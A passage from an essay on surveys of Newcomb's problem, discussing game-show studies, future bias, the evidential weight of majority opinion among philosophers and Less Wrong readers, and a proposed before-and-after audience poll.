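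Very few answered as Joyce would. In the second study, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 hoped to learn that they had taken it, and only five hoped to learn that they had refused. In the first study, the split was nine to six. The researchers infer that two-boxers outside philosophy generally don't distinguish between good news and a good choice. That inference may be premature, because participants had just stated their choice and may simply have wanted to be consistent. But their answers do suggest that most of them were not two-boxing for the reason philosophers usually give.

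The researchers tested one more explanation, that two-boxers might care less about the past in general. Many people prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future. This is called future bias. Participants imagined waking up unsure whether they had already taken a pill with painful or pleasant effects or still had to take it. In the first study, 40 percent of two-boxers and 36 percent of one-boxers showed future bias, and in the second, 38 percent and 42 percent. Neither difference is close to statistically significant. So a two-boxer who calls the contents of the box "over and done with" doesn't seem to have an unusual attitude to the past.

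### What a majority is worth

Arguing for evidential decision theory from a large majority for one box would require three premises: that choosing one box reveals an evidential intuition, that a widely shared intuition is a reason to accept the theory behind it, and that most people choose one box. Ninan disputes the first, and the second game-show study casts doubt on the third. The second premise has defenders, including Nozick, who argued in 1993 that a theory of choice should make room for both evidential and causal reasoning, partly because the problem provokes both intuitions. But psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in many kinds of decisions, so a popular answer could easily be wrong.

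The specialists' majority for two boxes deserves more weight, since they have presumably heard the objections. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* argues for one box but grants that expert opinion is a reason to reconsider. In the 2009 figures it cites, 40 philosophy undergraduates favored one box, 35 favored two, and 142 gave some other answer. Faculty preferred two boxes by about three to two, and specialists by 19 to 8. Perhaps people come to see that two-boxing is right as they learn more, or perhaps students who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists and then learn from others like them. The same process could have favored one-boxing on Less Wrong, where nearly every post on the subject argued for one box or assumed it. The people in these majorities did not work out their answers independently, and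 neither majority supplies an argument that the other side lacks.

Polls are better at showing which opinions go together. In the 2009 survey, philosophers who favored two boxes were more often atheists, but the correlation was only 0.125, too weak to predict much about anyone. A reader commenting on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* listed 17 groups in the later survey in which one-boxers were at least as common as two-boxers. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers 112 to 100 among philosophers who favor virtue ethics, and 84 to 67 among communitarians in political philosophy. With 100 questions to search, some groups like these would turn up by chance, so they are better treated as leads than as findings.

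A YouTube audience could help show whether the arguments change anyone's mind, which none of these surveys measured. Viewers would vote once after hearing the rules and again after hearing the case for each choice. The presenter would have to match each person's two votes, because the totals would stay the same if a fifth of the audience switched from one box to two and another fifth switched the other way.
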